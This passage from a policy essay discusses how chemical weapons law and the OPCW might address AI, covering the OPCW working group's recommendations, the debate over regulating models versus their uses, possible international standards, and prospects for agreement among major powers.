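The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has begun using language models to process governments' confidential reports on a system with no outside connection, and people still make the decisions. The OPCW's working group wants it to build something similar. Declarations to the OPCW now range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and staff have to type in the data from those in non-standard formats. The group points out that the OPCW therefore lacks the structured records it would need to spot odd patterns, let alone compare them with anything an AI regulator might send.

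### What the OPCW's advisers recommended

The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. Its report makes 16 recommendations. Several concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example in training inspectors, but five bear directly on the gap between chemical law and AI:

- Monitor automated laboratories by talking to their developers, assessing the technology regularly and running exercises based on real uses.
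- Keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to those that let the public in without any check.
- Build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.
- Draw up signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform.
- Explore using AI to find new routes to chemical weapons, particularly routes that rely on unscheduled ingredients.

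The group also wants the OPCW to encourage cloud laboratories and other technology providers to check their users, learn the control lists and look for suspicious requests. This seems manageable for cloud laboratories, since a RAND study that the group cites found only 15 organisations running them. Synthesis-planning tools are harder, because some are open source and have no company to persuade. The OPCW would have to be careful with its list of vendors, since a public version would show a poisoner which tools make no checks.

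All of this depends on persuasion, because the Convention's duties fall on states. The OPCW can't order a vendor to check its customers, make a developer hand over a model for testing, or fine a cloud laboratory. Accordingly, the recommendation on vendors is that the OPCW "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks. The recommendations don't bind the OPCW either. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by the group's vice-chair and an OPCW official, Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that political considerations rest with the Director-General and the member states.

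The OPCW has continued to hold meetings since March. Its annual workshop on the peaceful use of chemistry, held in Seoul in June, focused on AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). In September, China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that it drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries and included tabletop exercises. A Chinese vice-minister offered to help develop AI tools that support the Convention and to help poorer countries catch up.

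These events fit the group's advice on training and on pairing countries that have advanced AI with those that don't. They continue earlier work, including a similar workshop with China and a pilot training project that began before the group reported (OPCW, 2025). But the officials who attend gain no new powers over vendors unless their governments pass a law.

Money may also become a problem. The United States and the EU helped pay for the working group. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. That work is separate, but the halt suggests the OPCW can't rely on American money for the next stage of its work on AI.

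### Should the rules cover models or their uses?

Some rules apply to the model, such as required testing before release, and others to one use of it, such as required screening by cloud laboratories. Scholars and lawmakers disagree about which kind regulation should mainly rely on.

The argument for regulating models is that each one serves every sector. Instead of drug regulators, customs officers and factory inspectors each writing rules for chatbots in their own field, one regulator could deal with the developer and improve the answers everybody gets. Wang and colleagues mostly favour the opposing view, but they describe three advantages of regulating models. Officials can easily check how much computing power a developer used. They can also act before a model has hurt anyone, which matters if the harm would be catastrophic. And only a few companies build the largest models, so regulators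 can tell who they are.

Wang and colleagues object that a rule for a general-purpose model has to ignore the details that make each use risky and rely on technical features such as computing power. Companies can design around such features. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops cover plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky. The same criticism applies to lists of chemicals, which drug producers evaded by inventing designer precursors.

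Wang and colleagues propose that regulators study the whole "risk chain", from a person's first intention to the final harm. At each stage, regulators would ask what makes the next step difficult, which existing laws rely on that difficulty, and whether AI reduces it. Their example is biological weapons, but the method suits chemistry well. They describe one way AI undermines controls as showing people how to use easily available materials instead of restricted ones, which is the route through D and E.

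Rules on how a model may be used work well for banks and hospitals, which have regulators and something to lose. They are weaker in this case because a poisoner has neither, and his use of the model is already a crime. Only the developer, the seller and perhaps a laboratory can intervene beforehand.

There is less disagreement about when a rule on models is justified. Wang and colleagues accept such rules on three conditions: rules on uses must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. Chemistry arguably meets the first, since nobody can license every sale of a household product. It meets the second only in part, because a chemical attack could be severe, but the Amazon trial and Anthropic's expert ratings give only mixed evidence that models make one easier.

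Whether the third condition is met depends on the duty. Testing a model costs its developer money but doesn't make the model less useful to a toxicologist, whereas a ban on answering questions about synthesis would make it much less useful. On present evidence, the case for requiring tests of models on chemistry is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring broad refusals. Checks on use look most worthwhile at laboratories and specialist suppliers.

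Specialised tools may need separate treatment. FAS (2026) reported discussions of biological risk in which some participants worried that general-purpose models spread knowledge to more people, and others worried that specialised tools increase what experts can do. It is hard to write a single set of rules for both dangers. A synthesis planner that only drug companies use could reasonably have strict identity checks and few refusals, while a free chatbot might need light identity checks and many refusals.

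### Common standards without a new treaty

A company that checks its customers may lose some of them to a foreign rival that doesn't. Common international standards would make that less likely. They could describe how to test a model's knowledge of chemistry using harmless targets, what evidence a customer needs for verified access, and how a company in one country should warn the police in another. A chemist in Nairobi could then use one approval with developers in California and Hangzhou, and a regulator could compare test results from both.

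The Australia Group shows that countries can coordinate export controls without a treaty or inspectors. A similar group for AI and chemistry could start with the few countries that have leading developers or cloud laboratories. It could work from the EU's code of practice, which several American developers have signed.

Governments might agree only on a very weak standard, which companies could then use as a defence after an attack. That risk is smaller if countries are free to demand more than the standard requires and members review it every year. Rich countries might also write the standard and leave everyone else to follow it. Making an approved identity check international would not help a laboratory that can't afford it. The OPCW's training and pairing schemes could help poorer countries take part, but only if they start before the drafting is over.

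### Would the main powers agree?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis says calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. The main powers would have to see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they need to act on it. Lewis sees little sign that China or Russia accepts the need to act. He also thinks the talks must be small, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He would keep them out of the United Nations and would not let companies take part as equals.

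Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes a related point about the naval treaties of the 1920s, which limited battleship building. When Japan left the system in 1934, the countries that had kept to the limits had planned their navies around rules Japan no longer followed.

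Pacific Forum is more hopeful about cooperation on biological risks, arguing that the United States and China both have an interest in managing them as open-source models spread. They share a similar interest in chemistry, since neither government wants a private citizen to learn how to poison train passengers. A treaty on battleships, by contrast, limits something each side wants for itself. A country that secretly skipped its chemical tests might save its companies some money, but it would also leave its own people less safe. Lewis's worry about thresholds applies mainly to limits on training or computing power, and less to a shared test that leaves developers free to build what they like.

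A shared interest doesn't remove distrust, however. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the easiest subject for talks between the two countries, and thinks the dispute over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents complicate any discussion of misuse. If a common standard for reporting duties sent users' conversations to foreign police, it could expose the dissidents China is looking for.

Chemistry starts from a better position than biology because the Chemical Weapons Convention already has inspectors, laboratories and a budget. Its definition of a weapon also covers poisons designed with AI, just as NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) says the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's definition covers AI-designed germs. Lewis suggests asking what existing agreements, such as the biological treaty, need. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel,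 2025) describes that treaty as short of money and without useful means of enforcement, unlike its nuclear and chemical counterparts. President Trump promised in September 2025 to lead an international effort to enforce it with an AI verification system.

Two of Lewis's conditions fit this history poorly. Nearly every country belongs to the Convention, and chemical companies helped to shape its inspection rules, partly by hosting trial inspections before states signed it. China has also been willing to work on AI in this setting, hosting one of the working group's meetings in Shanghai even though the United States was helping to pay for the group.

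Some of Lewis's evidence concerns chemical weapons. To show how hard it is to verify biological weapons from a distance, he cites the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998. But the United States justified that attack with a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of a nerve agent. Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until the following year, so no state had the right to request an OPCW inspection of the factory. The case supports his point about remote evidence and also shows why a right to inspect is valuable.

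Lewis also argues that biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker, so AI changes less than people fear. He lists only two past attacks, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The argument is even weaker for chemical weapons, because a poison does not spread from person to person and attackers have used such weapons repeatedly, including in Tokyo, Syria and Salisbury. Governments therefore have more reason to act on chemical weapons than his essay suggests, though most of those attackers had a state or a large organisation behind them and did not need a chatbot's help.

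The Convention's inspections are harder to apply to AI models. Inspectors can count drums in a warehouse and sample a reactor, but a model's weights contain no chemicals. In principle, a member state could request a challenge inspection of an automated laboratory, where inspectors might find residues and the records of each experiment. They would learn almost nothing about what a model could explain from visiting a data centre. Routine inspections would rarely cover even the laboratories, because they mostly work with amounts far below the thresholds for declaring a site.

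Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover AI models would be very difficult, because a single member can block an amendment by voting against it. Members can take ordinary decisions by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. They could use that power to issue guidance on how national laws against assisting chemical weapons apply to AI companies and cloud laboratories. But issuing guidance by vote could deepen a dispute over how members make decisions. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that members were voting more and talking less, and that this was eroding the Convention's authority.

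The Convention already obliges each member to tell the OPCW about the laws it has passed to carry out the treaty. As a first step that needs no vote, a few governments could add a page on what they require of synthesis-planning companies, cloud laboratories and AI developers, even if they require nothing.
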